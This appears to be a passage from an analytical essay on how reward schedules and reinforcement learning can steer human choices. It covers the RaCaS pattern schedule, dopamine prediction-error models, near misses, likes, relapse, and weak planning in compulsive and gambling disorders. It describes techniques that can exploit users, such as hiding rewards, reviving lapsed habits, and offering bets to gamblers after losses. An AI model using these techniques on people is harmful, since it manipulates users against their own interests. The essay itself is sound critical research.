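*Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (Plonsky and Erev, 2017) introduced CATIE and analyzed what people do after a risky option produces a rare win. People are fairly likely to choose the option again immediately, but much less likely to do so on the choice after that. They then become more likely to choose it for about 15 trials, before the likelihood falls again. The simple value update can't produce this wave, because it predicts that a win's influence is strongest immediately and then fades.

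Plonsky and Erev attribute the wave to a search for patterns, combined with the hot stove effect and a tendency to change course after a surprise. In models of this kind, a player who has just seen a blank followed by a reward recalls earlier times when the two came in that order and picks the option that did best next. CATIE also includes inertia, the tendency to repeat the previous choice. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* notes that CATIE requires less working memory than an earlier model of pattern search.

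Looking for patterns is often sensible. *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* compares two strategies across many changing two-option problems. Using only past experiences that followed the same sequence of outcomes as the one just seen worked better than using the most recent experiences. A schedule that attracts people with a pattern exploits a method that usually serves them well.

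### A pattern that stops when people stray

Two doctoral students, Haran Shani-Narkiss and Oren Amsalem, entered the dynamic track with a program that contained no equation for learning. *Behind RaCaS* traces the idea to tests of the students' fixed schedules, when several colleagues clicking through hundreds of trials remarked that they had figured out the logic. The students guessed that people wanted both to collect the rewards and to feel they understood them.

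They called the program RaCaS, for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, give the basic schedule for a player who stays with the target:

| Trials | The target pays on |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | Every second click |
| 12–25 | Every third click |
| 26–40 | Every fourth click |
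| 41–60 | Every fifth click |
| 61–80 | Every fourth click |
| 81–100 | Every third click |

If the player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until she committed to the target again. After ten clicks in a row without a reward, the program switched to an easier pattern to draw her back. The other option gave no rewards at first. Later, the program placed that option's rewards on the same trials as the target's and left any remaining ones for the end of the game.

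Putting both rewards on the same trial hides the other option's reward very effectively, because a player who has worked out that every fourth click is rewarded will almost certainly choose the target on that click. The trained adversary needed a neural network to estimate when a player would stay with the target, but RaCaS could make the player's choices predictable by giving her a pattern to follow.

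The organizers recruited 3,521 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned each to one entry. Of these, 262 played against one of two slightly different versions of RaCaS. They chose the target 70.4% of the time with one version and 69.2% with the other, for a combined bias of 69.8%.

The steering also worked against the players' goal of collecting as many rewards as possible. Those who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time earned 28 rewards on average, while everyone else earned 24.6, though this may only be because people who explore are better players. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also report earnings under the other entries, where even the players with more lopsided choices averaged 28.6. RaCaS players as a whole earned about 25, roughly what they would have got by clicking at random. Because the organizers assigned people to entries at random, this difference is better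 evidence that the steering cost players money. The loss was at least three cents, more than a tenth of what the players won.

### Which approach won

The competition's organizers and the designers of RaCaS appear to disagree about the result. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude that choice engineering was the most successful method. But Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that an algorithm built on a qualitative idea beat every other entry.

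The two claims probably concern different tracks, in which case they are compatible. RaCaS was a dynamic entry, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say the organizers' 2023 preprint covers the static track. The winning static schedule was probably built from CATIE, since Plonsky helped create that model and co-authored the organizers' results paper, and the rules said that winners might be invited to become co-authors.

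The best static schedule produced a bias of about 65%, judging from the differences that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report between it and RaCaS. Their own best static schedule, designed by intuition, reached about 64%, which was not significantly different from the winner. It bunched the target's rewards near the start and placed some of the other option's rewards just after the target had given a reward, when people seldom switch. The static track is therefore only weak evidence that a mathematical model steers people better than good intuition does.

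RaCaS's lead over the static winner is equally weak evidence for hunches, because a program that reacts to each player has an advantage over a fixed schedule. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, switching from a fixed schedule to an adaptive one raised the bias from 64% to 70%, even though both used the same model of the player. That gain is about as large as RaCaS's lead. A fairer test would compare RaCaS with an adaptive program that uses an accurate model of people.

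### A hand-written rule and a trained adversary

The closest available comparison is the trained adversary described in the previous section, which reached 70% on the same task. The two programs were tested on different groups of people, so the near-tie is partly luck. Still, the program two students designed with help from colleagues did about as well as a neural network trained on the recorded choices of hundreds of people, so a company that wanted to steer its users this way would not need advanced AI.

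The static schedules also help show how much the adversary's neural network added to obvious tricks, which the adversary experiment left open. A fixed list of rewards, designed by intuition and identical for every player, produced a bias of about 64%. If the results carry over between the experiments, about 14 of the adversary's 20 percentage points above an even split required no adaptation to the player, and adapting to each person added perhaps six.

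The trained adversary is still just as concerning. RaCaS required someone to notice that people enjoy working out a pattern, turn that observation into rules and adjust the rules through repeated tests. The adversary found an equally effective method without that insight, and a training process could also learn to exploit a weakness that no psychologist has described.

Neither result shows how strongly people's choices could be steered. Seventy percent might be close to the limit when both options must carry 25 rewards, but Shani-Narkiss and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound because they chose many of the settings arbitrarily. They also contrast their effect of 1.16 standard deviations with the average effect of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. A meta-analysis put that average at 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.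 The comparison favors RaCaS, which had 100 rounds of feedback in a controlled game with almost nothing at stake. But apps also get many rounds of feedback from their users, so one-off nudges may be a poor guide to what an app can do.

Most apps also have less control than RaCaS, which set the rewards for both options. The news app from the first section can give its own stories a pattern, but it can't hide the good chapters in the commuter's book. A marketplace or streaming service has more control because it hosts the alternatives too. If a streaming service showed a viewer two weak films from a rival studio first, she might not go looking for the good ones.

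### Do people like regularity, or just find it easier to follow?

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that people value regularity for its own sake. They cite an earlier study in which people gave up money to see information that fitted a stereotype, but they acknowledge that direct evidence is scarce.

The hot stove effect suggests a simpler explanation. Under the value update, three unrewarded clicks in a row would cut the target's value from 0.5 to 0.06, and the player would probably leave. But someone who knows that every fourth click is rewarded has no reason to be disappointed by the three before it. The pattern may therefore protect the target from the hot stove effect, but not the other option. People would then stay because they could predict the rewards, whether or not they enjoyed the regularity.

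Ordinary reward learning could also account for part of the result. As far as players could tell, the target paid more per click than the other option, because so many of the other option's rewards were hidden. Leaving the target also delayed its next reward, so the "stick" took away money as well as predictability. The trained adversary did equally well by rewarding the target only occasionally once players had settled on it. If those rewards followed no pattern players could detect, good early rewards and concealment can produce this much bias without regularity.

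Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the appeal of predictability from a feeling of control or a dislike of risk, but they argue that models based only on reward learning can't explain why structure mattered so much. This is a fair objection to the simple value update, but a weaker one against CATIE, a quantitative model that includes a search for patterns.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving two groups the same number of rewards at the same average spacing, but on a regular schedule for one group and an irregular schedule for the other. If people stayed longer with the regular schedule, the pattern would matter beyond the amount of reward. To show that people like regularity in itself, the experimenters would also have to tell them what each option pays and see whether they give up money to stay with the regular one. The answer affects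 what would help, because showing people the alternative should get them to leave if they stay only because they can't see it, but might not if they like the pattern.

### Seeing what the other option would have paid

If a game showed players both outcomes after every choice, a program could no longer hide rewards on the option they ignored. Dan and Loewenstein mention this full feedback as a possible extension of their contest. Other experiments suggest that it would help, but less than one might expect.

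In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022) had 525 people each make 100 choices between a safe option that always paid 250 points and a risky one that paid 500 or nothing. For some of them, the chance of getting the 500 points rose by one percentage point per trial, from 1% to 100%, so the risky option was worse on average in the first half and better in the second. This is a clear example of the hot stove problem, because the people who had sensibly avoided the risky option were the least likely to see it improve.

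In the second half, people who saw only their own outcomes (partial feedback) chose the better option 44% of the time. Those who also saw what the other option would have paid (full feedback) chose it 52% of the time, so even they were slow to switch. For another group, the risky option started out good and got worse, and they could watch it decline while they were using it. In the second half, this group chose the better option 67% of the time with partial feedback and 64% with full feedback. Full feedback closed about half of the gap between the two situations. The rest appears to come from people holding on to early impressions even when they can see evidence against them.

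Noticing the change also seems to matter. After the game, Konstantinidis and colleagues asked people whether one option had become better or worse during play. Those who had noticed chose the better option more often, and the difference was largest when the avoided option had improved. This suggests that a service might help its users more by telling them plainly that an option has improved than by showing them outcomes to interpret. It doesn't prove that telling them would help, since attentive people may just be better at the task.

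Showing people the outcomes they missed can also make them take more risks. When the risky option's chance of paying stayed at 50%, people chose it 38% of the time if they saw only the results of their own choices, and 44% if they also saw the results of the option they had not chosen. A gambling app might get its users to bet more by showing them every prize they had just missed.

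## Unpredictable rewards and the dopamine signal

Gambling apps, like slot machines, pay out at moments their users can't predict. Popular accounts explain the pull of such rewards with dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others. Neuroscientists have recorded what dopamine cells do when rewards arrive, and most of them interpret the recordings quite differently from the popular idea that each win, like or notification delivers a "dopamine hit" that people come back for.

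### What the neurons respond to

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared recordings from monkeys with a learning algorithm from computer science. In one task, a monkey got a drop of juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Before training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the burst came when the light went on, and the juice no longer caused one. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its resting rate when the juice would have arrived, more than a second after the light.

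A single formula accounts for all three observations:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is close to the fuller version of the prediction error in the first section, with s for the situation the animal is leaving, s′ for the one it enters, r for any reward on the way, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, to reduce the weight of later rewards. If γ is 1 and the juice is worth 1, the errors are:

| Event | Before training | After training |
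|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 |
| Juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

After training, the light still causes a prediction error because the monkey can't tell when it will come on, but the juice doesn't because the light lets the monkey predict it.

### Errors that never go away

Now suppose the commuter's news app has a good story on one morning in four, at random. Once she has learned this rate, V stays near 0.25. A good story produces an error of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and an empty morning produces 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. These errors continue because she can't learn to predict which mornings will have a good story. But the negative errors are three times as common as the positive ones, so the errors average (0.75 − 3 × 0.25)/4 = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one good story raises V from 0.25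 to 0.325, and three empty mornings bring it back to about 0.24.

Unpredictable rewards therefore keep causing bursts of dopamine, as in the popular explanation, but that explanation omits the dips, which stop the value from growing. If the app had a good story every morning, V would rise to 1 and the stories would stop causing errors. With a book worth 0.5 and β = 5, the commuter would open this reliable app 92% of the time and the unreliable one 22% of the time under the softmax rule. On the standard account, a company that made a good app unpredictable by holding back stories would lose visits.

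The word "hit" also suggests pleasure, and dopamine is a poor measure of that. Redish describes experiments in which Berridge and Robinson read rats' facial expressions for signs of enjoyment and disgust. Changing the rats' dopamine signals altered how strongly a reward reinforced their behavior but did not affect their expressions of pleasure. Changing their opioid signals did affect those expressions.

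One experiment with monkeys seemed to show that uncertainty is itself appealing. Fiorillo and colleagues showed the animals five pictures, each followed two seconds later by juice with a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The average firing of dopamine neurons rose during the wait, and the rise was largest at 50%, where the outcome was least certain. They suggested that this rise signals uncertainty and might help explain why people gamble.

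*Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* (Niv, Duff and Dayan, 2005) argues that the ramp is a by-product of averaging. Dopamine neurons fire only two to four times a second at rest, so they can speed up much more than they can slow down. Firing rises by about 270% for a positive error and falls by only about 55% for a negative one. When researchers average over many trials, the bursts outweigh the dips, even if the underlying errors cancel exactly. The average ramps up because errors from recent trials move back in time from the juice toward the picture as the monkey learns.

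A variation on the task supports this explanation. When a gap separated the end of the picture from the juice, the monkeys had more reason to be uncertain, yet the ramp shrank or disappeared. Niv and colleagues add that even a real uncertainty signal would come too late to attract anyone to a gamble, because in the standard model a choice depends on the value of the cue, and the ramp starts after the cue.

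The lopsided firing still leaves a question about learning, since Niv and colleagues assume that the brain corrects for it. Suppose instead that each dip counted for only a fraction d of its proper size. If p is the chance of a reward of 1, V would settle where the two kinds of error balance:

p(1 − V) = d(1 − p)V, so V = p / [p + d(1 − p)]

Niv and colleagues used d = 1/6 to simulate the recordings. With that value and p = 0.25, V would settle at 0.67 instead of 0.25. Someone who learned this way would badly overrate a slot machine, but V could not exceed 1, the size of the reward.

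### A signal that learning cannot cancel

A drug might escape this limit, as it does in the 2004 model from the first section. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, built that model on the fact that cocaine and some other drugs raise dopamine levels chemically, whether or not the user expected the dose. The error becomes:

δ = max{γᵈ[R + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D}

D is the surge of dopamine that the drug causes directly. In some of Redish's simulations, the drug gave an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of 0.025. At a learning rate of 0.1, V would first climb to the value of the ordinary reward and then gain 0.0025 with each dose, doubling after about 400 more doses. The simulated user first takes the drug because it is rewarding and becomes addicted much later.

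The simulated users also became less sensitive to the drug's price as they gained experience, although they could still choose an alternative reward if it was large enough. Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values really grow without limit, because the body adapts to drugs. In a version of the model where each dose made dopamine 1% less effective, values stayed finite and the simulated behavior was similar.

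The model predicts that animals will keep learning about new cues for a drug, which would be an exception to an effect called blocking. If a light reliably comes before food, and an experimenter then adds a sound at the same time as the light, rats learn very little about the sound. They already expect the food when they see the light, so there is no prediction error to learn from. A drug that always adds D would always produce an error, so the rats would learn about the sound too.

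Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found that blocking occurred as usual. In *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* (2014), Jaffe, Pham and colleagues used nicotine, which they thought would be a better test because it strengthens the bursts of dopamine neurons, while cocaine tends to quiet the neurons. They trained 134 rats with either food or nicotine, then measured what share of the rats' lever presses went to the lever that turned on the second cue. Among the food rats, the share was 59% if the first cue had already predicted the food and 69% if it hadn't, which is the normal blocking effect. The nicotine rats showed no such difference, at 57% and 55%.

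These nicotine results are weaker than they look. Even when nothing blocked their learning, the nicotine rats scored 55%, which was not reliably above the 50% expected from a rat that had learned nothing, so there was hardly any learning to block. The evidence that food and nicotine produced different patterns was also weak (p = 0.08).

The case for the model therefore rests on seven rats, the quarter that had responded most strongly to the first nicotine cue. Their share of presses fell from 91% for the first cue to 74% for the second. In eight comparable food rats, it fell from 92% to 66%. Only the drop in the food rats was statistically significant, but with groups this small, that doesn't show the two drops differ.

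Another test contradicted the model. In *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010) trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. In the model, even a small dose adds value, so the remaining lever should have become more attractive. Redish later acknowledged that the results did not fit this prediction and suggested that it might hold only for the minority of animals that lose control of their drug use. Runaway value is a possible route into addiction, but researchers haven't shown that it is the usual one.

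### Does software have an equivalent?

An app can supply rewards and cues, but its users can learn to expect both, so neither works like D. To keep the commuter's error at a constant +0.2 with a learning rate of 0.5, the app would have to make each story 0.1 better than the last, forever. It can do this for a while as it learns her tastes, but in that case the value grows because the stories really are better for her, or at least more rewarding.

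Novelty comes closest to an exception. Schultz and colleagues report that dopamine neurons also respond to new things that make an animal turn and look, but that the response to most stimuli disappears after a few presentations. A feed with millions of videos never has to repeat one, so it might keep renewing this response. But a user can also learn to expect something new at every swipe. If novelty acts as part of the reward, the value she places on the feed will come to include it and then stop rising.

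A more realistic worry is that people fail to count their losses. The simulated gamblers who explained away their losses kept overvaluing gambling, even without a simulated drug. Software can encourage people to explain away losses, for example by giving every losing game a new theme. The values they learn would be too high, perhaps by a lot, but would not grow without limit.

### Patients whose medicine makes them gamble

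The human evidence that dopamine can bring on compulsive behavior comes largely from patients with Parkinson's disease, who gradually lose dopamine neurons and take drugs to compensate. One drug is levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine. Others, called dopamine agonists, stimulate the brain's dopamine receptors directly. On these drugs, some patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, often with no history of psychiatric problems.

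Fleury, Pirondini and colleagues (2026), in *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework*, report that such impulse control disorders affect 7.2% of patients on levodopa, 14% on agonists and 17.7% on both. These figures cover all the disorders, so the share who gamble is smaller. Doctors also choose a drug to suit the patient, so the groups may have differed before treatment. But the same problems appear in people who take agonists for restless legs syndrome or a type of pituitary tumor, so Parkinson's is unlikely to be the only cause. It probably contributes, since the disorders are more common in Parkinson's patients than in people with restless legs syndrome.

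The risk also depends on the patient. Most people on these drugs never develop a disorder, and those who do tended to seek novelty more, respond more strongly to rewards and mind punishment less before the disorder began.

Researchers have not settled how the drugs do this. Fleury and colleagues point to a type of dopamine receptor, D3, that is plentiful in the brain's reward regions and that agonists stimulate strongly. This stimulation is fairly continuous, so it can't mark each win the way D marks each dose in Redish's model, but it might fill in the dips that follow losses. In the formula above, d would then fall toward 0 and V would rise toward 1, and a patient would value a machine that pays one time in four almost as if it always paid. This is conjecture, but it would explain how someone could start gambling on machines that had not changed.

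In these cases the drug changed the patients without changing the gambling available to them, whereas an app can change only what it presents to its users. The cases show that dopamine is involved in compulsive gambling, but they are far from showing that an app can reproduce the drug's effect.

### Why people keep going when the rewards stop

If unpredictable rewards don't inflate an option's value, their effect on behavior must have another source. A variable-ratio schedule rewards actions at unpredictable moments, for example one action in four on average. Animals on this kind of schedule tend to work fast and steadily, with no obvious moment to stop. On a fixed schedule, which rewards exactly every fourth action, they usually pause after each reward, when the next three actions are sure to bring nothing.

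The larger difference appears after the rewards end. The learned behavior then declines, which is called extinction, but it usually declines more slowly if it was rewarded only some of the time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

The simple value update predicts the reverse. Suppose the commuter quits the app when V falls below 0.1, and her learning rate is 0.2. If she had found a good story every morning, V would start at 1 and she would quit after 11 mornings without one. If she had found one on a quarter of mornings, V would start at 0.25 and she would quit after five. Redish concedes that a simple decay of value is a poor model of extinction.

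This is probably because she can't tell that anything has changed. After months of daily good stories, a single empty morning is a clear sign that something is wrong. But if good stories appeared at random on a quarter of mornings, she would have about a 6% chance of seeing none on ten mornings in a row. She could therefore reasonably keep checking for two working weeks after the app had run out of good stories.

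A company can benefit from this without withholding anything. If its content gets worse, users who are accustomed to dry spells will be slow to notice, and a system trained on return visits will get a delayed signal of the harm. The company also saves money because it needs less good material to fill a feed. But rarer rewards also lower V, so a company might compromise by starting with frequent rewards and thinning them out, as RaCaS did. The rewards in RaCaS followed a regular pattern, though, so an app can hold people with sparse rewards even if those rewards are predictable.

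### Near misses

A slot machine can also influence players through how it displays a loss. In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) had volunteers play a simplified slot machine. When the reel stopped just short of a win, players found this less pleasant than a clear loss, yet they wanted to play more. This happened only when they had set up the gamble themselves. In brain scans, near misses activated parts of the striatum and insula that also responded to wins.

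Prediction errors alone don't explain the result. Suppose a spin is worth 0.1 at the start, and its value rises to 0.5 as the reel slows down beside the winning symbol. When the reel slips past, the player has had one error of +0.4 and another of −0.5. They add up to −0.1, the same as the error from an ordinary loss. The near miss produces larger errors along the way, but it gives the player no reason to value the next spin more highly.

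Mistaking a game of chance for a game of skill would explain more. In a game of skill, a near miss can show that a player is getting closer to success. A basketball player whose shot hits the rim is closer to scoring than one whose shot misses the backboard. A slot-machine player who chose the symbol herself may react as though she were getting closer, which would fit the finding that near misses had an effect only on people who had some control. Redish and colleagues listed this confusion of chance with skill among their ten points of failure.

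It is doubtful that near misses make people gamble for longer. In *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2020) tested pigeons and then people, and found that near misses did not make either persist more than clear losses did once the wins had stopped. People who say they want to play again after a near miss may not go on to play many extra spins.

Brain scans can't settle the matter either, because activity in the striatum does not measure dopamine. Klein-Flügge, Hunt and colleagues (2011), in *Dissociable Reward and Timing Signals in Human Midbrain and Ventral Striatum*, scanned people while they learned about rewards. Activity in the midbrain, where the dopamine neurons are, fitted the prediction-error formula, but activity in the ventral striatum, which receives their signals, did not. The striatal activity tracked the timing of rewards but not their size, because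 the task depended on timing.

### Likes as rewards

The most direct evidence that people learn from social media feedback in this way is *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, by Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021). They analyzed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on several platforms. In their model, likes function as rewards, much as food pellets do in animal experiments. Posting takes effort, but a person who waits misses likes she could be collecting. The higher her recent rate of likes, the more she misses with each idle hour, and the sooner she should post again.

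People's posts followed this pattern. But popular users may post often for other reasons, so Lindström and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which they controlled the likes that 176 people received on an imitation social media site. People posted sooner when the average rate of likes was higher, which shows that the likes influenced their posting.

The study establishes that whoever decides how many people see a post has some control over how soon its author writes another. It is often taken as proof that unpredictable likes hook people, but it concerns the average rate of likes, and its model would also fit a person who got the same number on every post. Posting more often in response to approval also doesn't show that anyone is acting against their own wishes.

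### Why old behavior returns

A person who stops using an app usually retains what she learned from it. Animals that have stopped responding to a cue often start again after a break, and they relearn the response much faster than they first learned it. If extinction simply reduced V to zero, they would have to learn the response from scratch.

The usual explanation is that extinction teaches a second lesson, such as "the stories have stopped", which competes with the first one without replacing it. Cues that suggest the old situation is back then revive the old behavior. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, propose that animals store something else. They learn how often a reward was preceded by a cue, and use Bayes' rule to work out how often the cue will be followed by a reward:

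P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Say the commuter's phone has buzzed 100 times, ten good stories have followed, and no good story has ever come without a buzz. The backward link, from story to buzz, is then 100%, and the formula gives 1 × 10/100 = 10% as the chance that the next buzz brings a good story. If the stories stop, P(reward) falls to zero and she loses interest in the buzz. But the backward link stays at 100%, because no story has come without a buzz, so her interest can recover almost immediately once a few stories return.

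This theory implies that the way to erase the link is to supply the reward without the cue. Jeong and colleagues tested this in mice that had learned to expect sugar water after either of two tones. One group then heard only the first tone, without reward, until they stopped licking in response to it. Another group also heard the first tone without reward, but these trials were mixed with rewarded trials of the second tone, so the mice kept getting sugar water without hearing the first tone beforehand.

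When the first tone brought sugar again, mice in the first group relearned it within a few trials. The second group took as long as they had the first time, and 40% never relearned it. When the researchers suppressed dopamine neurons during the rewards that followed the second tone, the mice kept the old memory. In another group, these rewards began only after days of unrewarded first tones, and they still weakened the memory. The usual explanation does not easily account for this, because by then the mice should have linked the first tone to the old situation, which should have protected the memory.

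If people work the same way, deleting an app or muting it for a month leaves the old link intact, and a single well-timed, rewarding message could restore the behavior. A system trained to win back lapsed users would have many opportunities to discover this. Reading the same kind of stories in a newspaper might weaken the link more than going without them. An unrelated pleasure might do little, because in rats the erasure was specific to the type of reward. These are extrapolations from a preprint about mice licking for sugar and are not yet a sound basis for planning treatment.

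### What does dopamine encode?

The idea of backward-looking memory is part of a wider challenge to the prediction-error account. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) makes this challenge, arguing from experiments in mice that dopamine signals which events are worth finding a cause for. On this view, when a meaningful event such as a reward occurs, the animal looks back to see what came before it. In many experiments the dopamine signal would look just like a prediction error, which could explain why the standard account has done so well.

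The two accounts differ over how quickly animals learn. In Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, thirsty mice heard a short tone before each sip of sugar water. Mice that waited 60 seconds between trials needed 94 trials on average to learn that the tone predicted the sugar water, while mice that waited 600 seconds needed 8.8. Both groups therefore learned after about the same total time, and the first group apparently learned nothing extra from nine out of ten of its rewards. Waits of 30 and 300 seconds gave a similar ratio, with 176 trials against 17.

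Dopamine followed the same rule, with responses to the tone appearing after 36 trials in one group and 3.6 in the other. A prediction-error model can match these results with a different learning rate for each spacing, but it doesn't explain why the rates should be proportional to the wait. Burke and colleagues also saw the dopamine response to the sugar grow early in training, when a prediction error should shrink.

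*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) proposes an addition to the standard account. It reports a second dopamine signal, in the tail of the mouse striatum, that responds to how unexpected an action is, regardless of the reward. This signal strengthens the animal's tendency to repeat what it has done before in the same situation. On its own, the signal could not teach mice to seek rewards, but together with reward prediction errors it made their learned responses more stable.

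The standard account still has the stronger position. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* treats it as the accepted description of short bursts of activity in dopamine neurons and as an organizing principle for neuroscience more generally. The backward-looking theory has made some striking predictions that came true, but the 2022 paper and both 2026 papers come from the same laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. Other groups will have to repeat the key experiments, preferably including some in people. The brain may also use several of these signals at once.

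### If the standard account is wrong

Most of the evidence about exploitation comes from measurements of behavior, so it does not depend on what dopamine neurons do. This is true of the adversary that steered people's choices between two squares and succeeded 70% of the time. It is also true of persistence after irregular rewards, the return of old behavior, and the effect of likes on posting.

It is less certain which schedule does the most harm. On the standard account with a fixed learning rate, a feed that delivers ten small rewards in an hour should build an association faster than one that delivers a single reward of the same size. If Burke and colleagues' rule holds for people, both feeds would build it equally fast, and a company could not speed up learning by adding rewards. People would also learn more from each reward when rewards are spread out, as they are on an irregular schedule.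 An auditor who counted only rewards per session could then rank two apps in the wrong order.

If the action signal strengthens repeated behavior without any reward, opening an app would strengthen the habit of opening it even when the user finds nothing there. The value update would not account for this effect. The comparison with drugs gets little support from any of these theories, because it requires a signal that experience can't correct, and neither the standard account nor its rivals describe a way for software to produce one.

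## Weak planning and compulsive behavior

Software can keep people doing something they would rather stop even without a drug-like signal. They may act without planning and repeat what was rewarding before, like the commuter who keeps opening her news app during the journalists' strike. Some researchers think people who plan less are more prone to compulsion. If so, weak planners would be easy targets for an optimizing system, which might also make other people vulnerable by disrupting their planning.

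### A coin by the unusual route

Most of the evidence comes from a game called the two-step task. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, had 17 people play 201 rounds of the original version. In each round, the player first chooses between two symbols, here called left and right. Left takes her to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen 30% of the time, and right does the reverse. Each screen shows two more symbols, and the one she picks pays either a coin or nothing. The chances that these four symbols pay drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so she has to keep learning which ones are good. The 70/30 odds stay fixed.

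Suppose a player chooses left, reaches the blue screen by the rare 30% route, and wins a coin there. A model-free learner chooses left again because it led to a coin. A planner concludes that the blue screen has a better symbol than she thought, and switches to right because right usually leads there. If the player had won the coin on the pink screen, where left usually leads, both learners would have repeated left, so the game needs rare transitions to tell them apart.

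To put numbers on this, let every symbol start with a value of 0.5 and let the learning rate be 0.5. The coin raises the blue symbol to 0.75, and the planner then values her first choices like this:

Q_plan(left) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Q_plan(right) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

A model-free learner who gives the first choice full credit for the coin raises left to 0.75 and leaves right at 0.5. Daw and colleagues assumed that real people combine the two kinds of value, with a weight w on planning:

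Q = w × Q_plan + (1 − w) × Q_free

With β = 5 in the softmax rule, the next first choice comes out as follows:

| Player | Value of left | Value of right | Chance of repeating left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely model-free (w = 0) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 78% |
| Mixed (w = 0.39) | 0.68 | 0.57 | 64% |
| Pure planner (w = 1) | 0.575 | 0.675 | 38% |

Researchers estimate a real player's w, along with her learning rate and other parameters, by finding the values that make her recorded choices most probable. Repeating left in this round is evidence for a low w, because a model-free player would do so 78% of the time and a planner only 38%. One round is weak evidence, so the estimate uses all 200 or so. The median w in Daw and colleagues' experiment was 0.39, and the middle half of the players ranged from 0.29 to 0.59.

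Many later studies use a simpler planning score, which compares how much a reward raises the chance that a player repeats her first choice after common transitions and after rare ones. A planner responds to rewards in opposite ways after the two kinds of transition, so she scores high. A model-free learner responds the same way after both and should score zero. This score has an advantage over w, which weighs planning against the influence of past rewards and can therefore be low either because someone plans little or because past rewards affect her strongly.

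### Planning in people with compulsive disorders

*Disorders of compulsivity* (Voon, Derbyshire and colleagues, 2014) compared how each of several patient groups and healthy people of similar age and sex did the task. The estimated w was lower in 31 obese people with binge eating disorder, 32 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and 23 people who had recently given up methamphetamine. It was not lower in 31 obese people who did not binge, which suggests that the difference is related to bingeing rather than weight.

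The planning measure w was not lower in 30 people who had given up alcohol either, although Voon and colleagues had predicted it would be. Those who had been abstinent longer had a higher w, so planning may recover after people stop drinking. But the same pattern would appear if weak planners relapsed sooner, leaving mostly strong planners among the long-term abstainers.

Patients with one diagnosis often have others, which makes it hard to tell which symptoms are linked to weak planning. Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues therefore studied symptoms in the general population (*Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, 2016). They first tested 548 online workers and found that those with more OCD symptoms planned less. In their main sample of 1,413 people, weak planning was also associated with symptoms of eating disorders, alcohol addiction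 and impulsivity, but not with depression, anxiety, social anxiety or apathy.

They then set the diagnoses aside and used 209 items from nine questionnaires to look for groups of symptoms that tended to occur together. They named the three resulting dimensions anxious-depression, social withdrawal, and compulsive behavior and intrusive thought. Only the last one predicted weak planning. Planning scores were 17% lower for each standard deviation increase on that dimension.

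These online workers did not need a diagnosis to take part, so *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity* (Gillan, Kalanthroff and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison in 285 patients with OCD, generalized anxiety disorder or both. An OCD diagnosis did not predict planning (p = 0.18), but patients who reported more compulsive behavior planned less (p = 0.003). Obsessive thoughts without compulsive behavior were not linked to weaker planning. A recorded OCD diagnosis would therefore do little to help a system find weak planners.

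Gambling is a useful test because it involves no drug that could have damaged people's ability to plan. In *Reduced model-based decision-making in gambling disorder*, Wyckmans, Otto and colleagues (2019) recruited 49 problem gamblers and 33 healthy people, and analyzed 45 of the gamblers. The gamblers scored lower on planning (p < 0.05), while past rewards influenced both groups about equally. The gamblers won a coin in 54.8% of rounds, compared with 57.3% for the healthy group.

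Wyckmans and colleagues emphasize that the gamblers planned less mainly after rounds without a coin, but their figures support this only weakly. Planning fell by an estimated 0.16 after rounds without a coin and 0.09 after rounds with one, and the second estimate is so imprecise that the two might well be equal. The reaction times are more persuasive. Gamblers took an average of 397 milliseconds to make their next choice after a round without a coin and 433 after a round with one, whereas the healthy players' speed did not reliably change. The gamblers with the most symptoms sped up the most. This fits with loss chasing, in which a gambler bets again to win back losses, and suggests that the moment after a loss is a bad time to offer such a person another bet.

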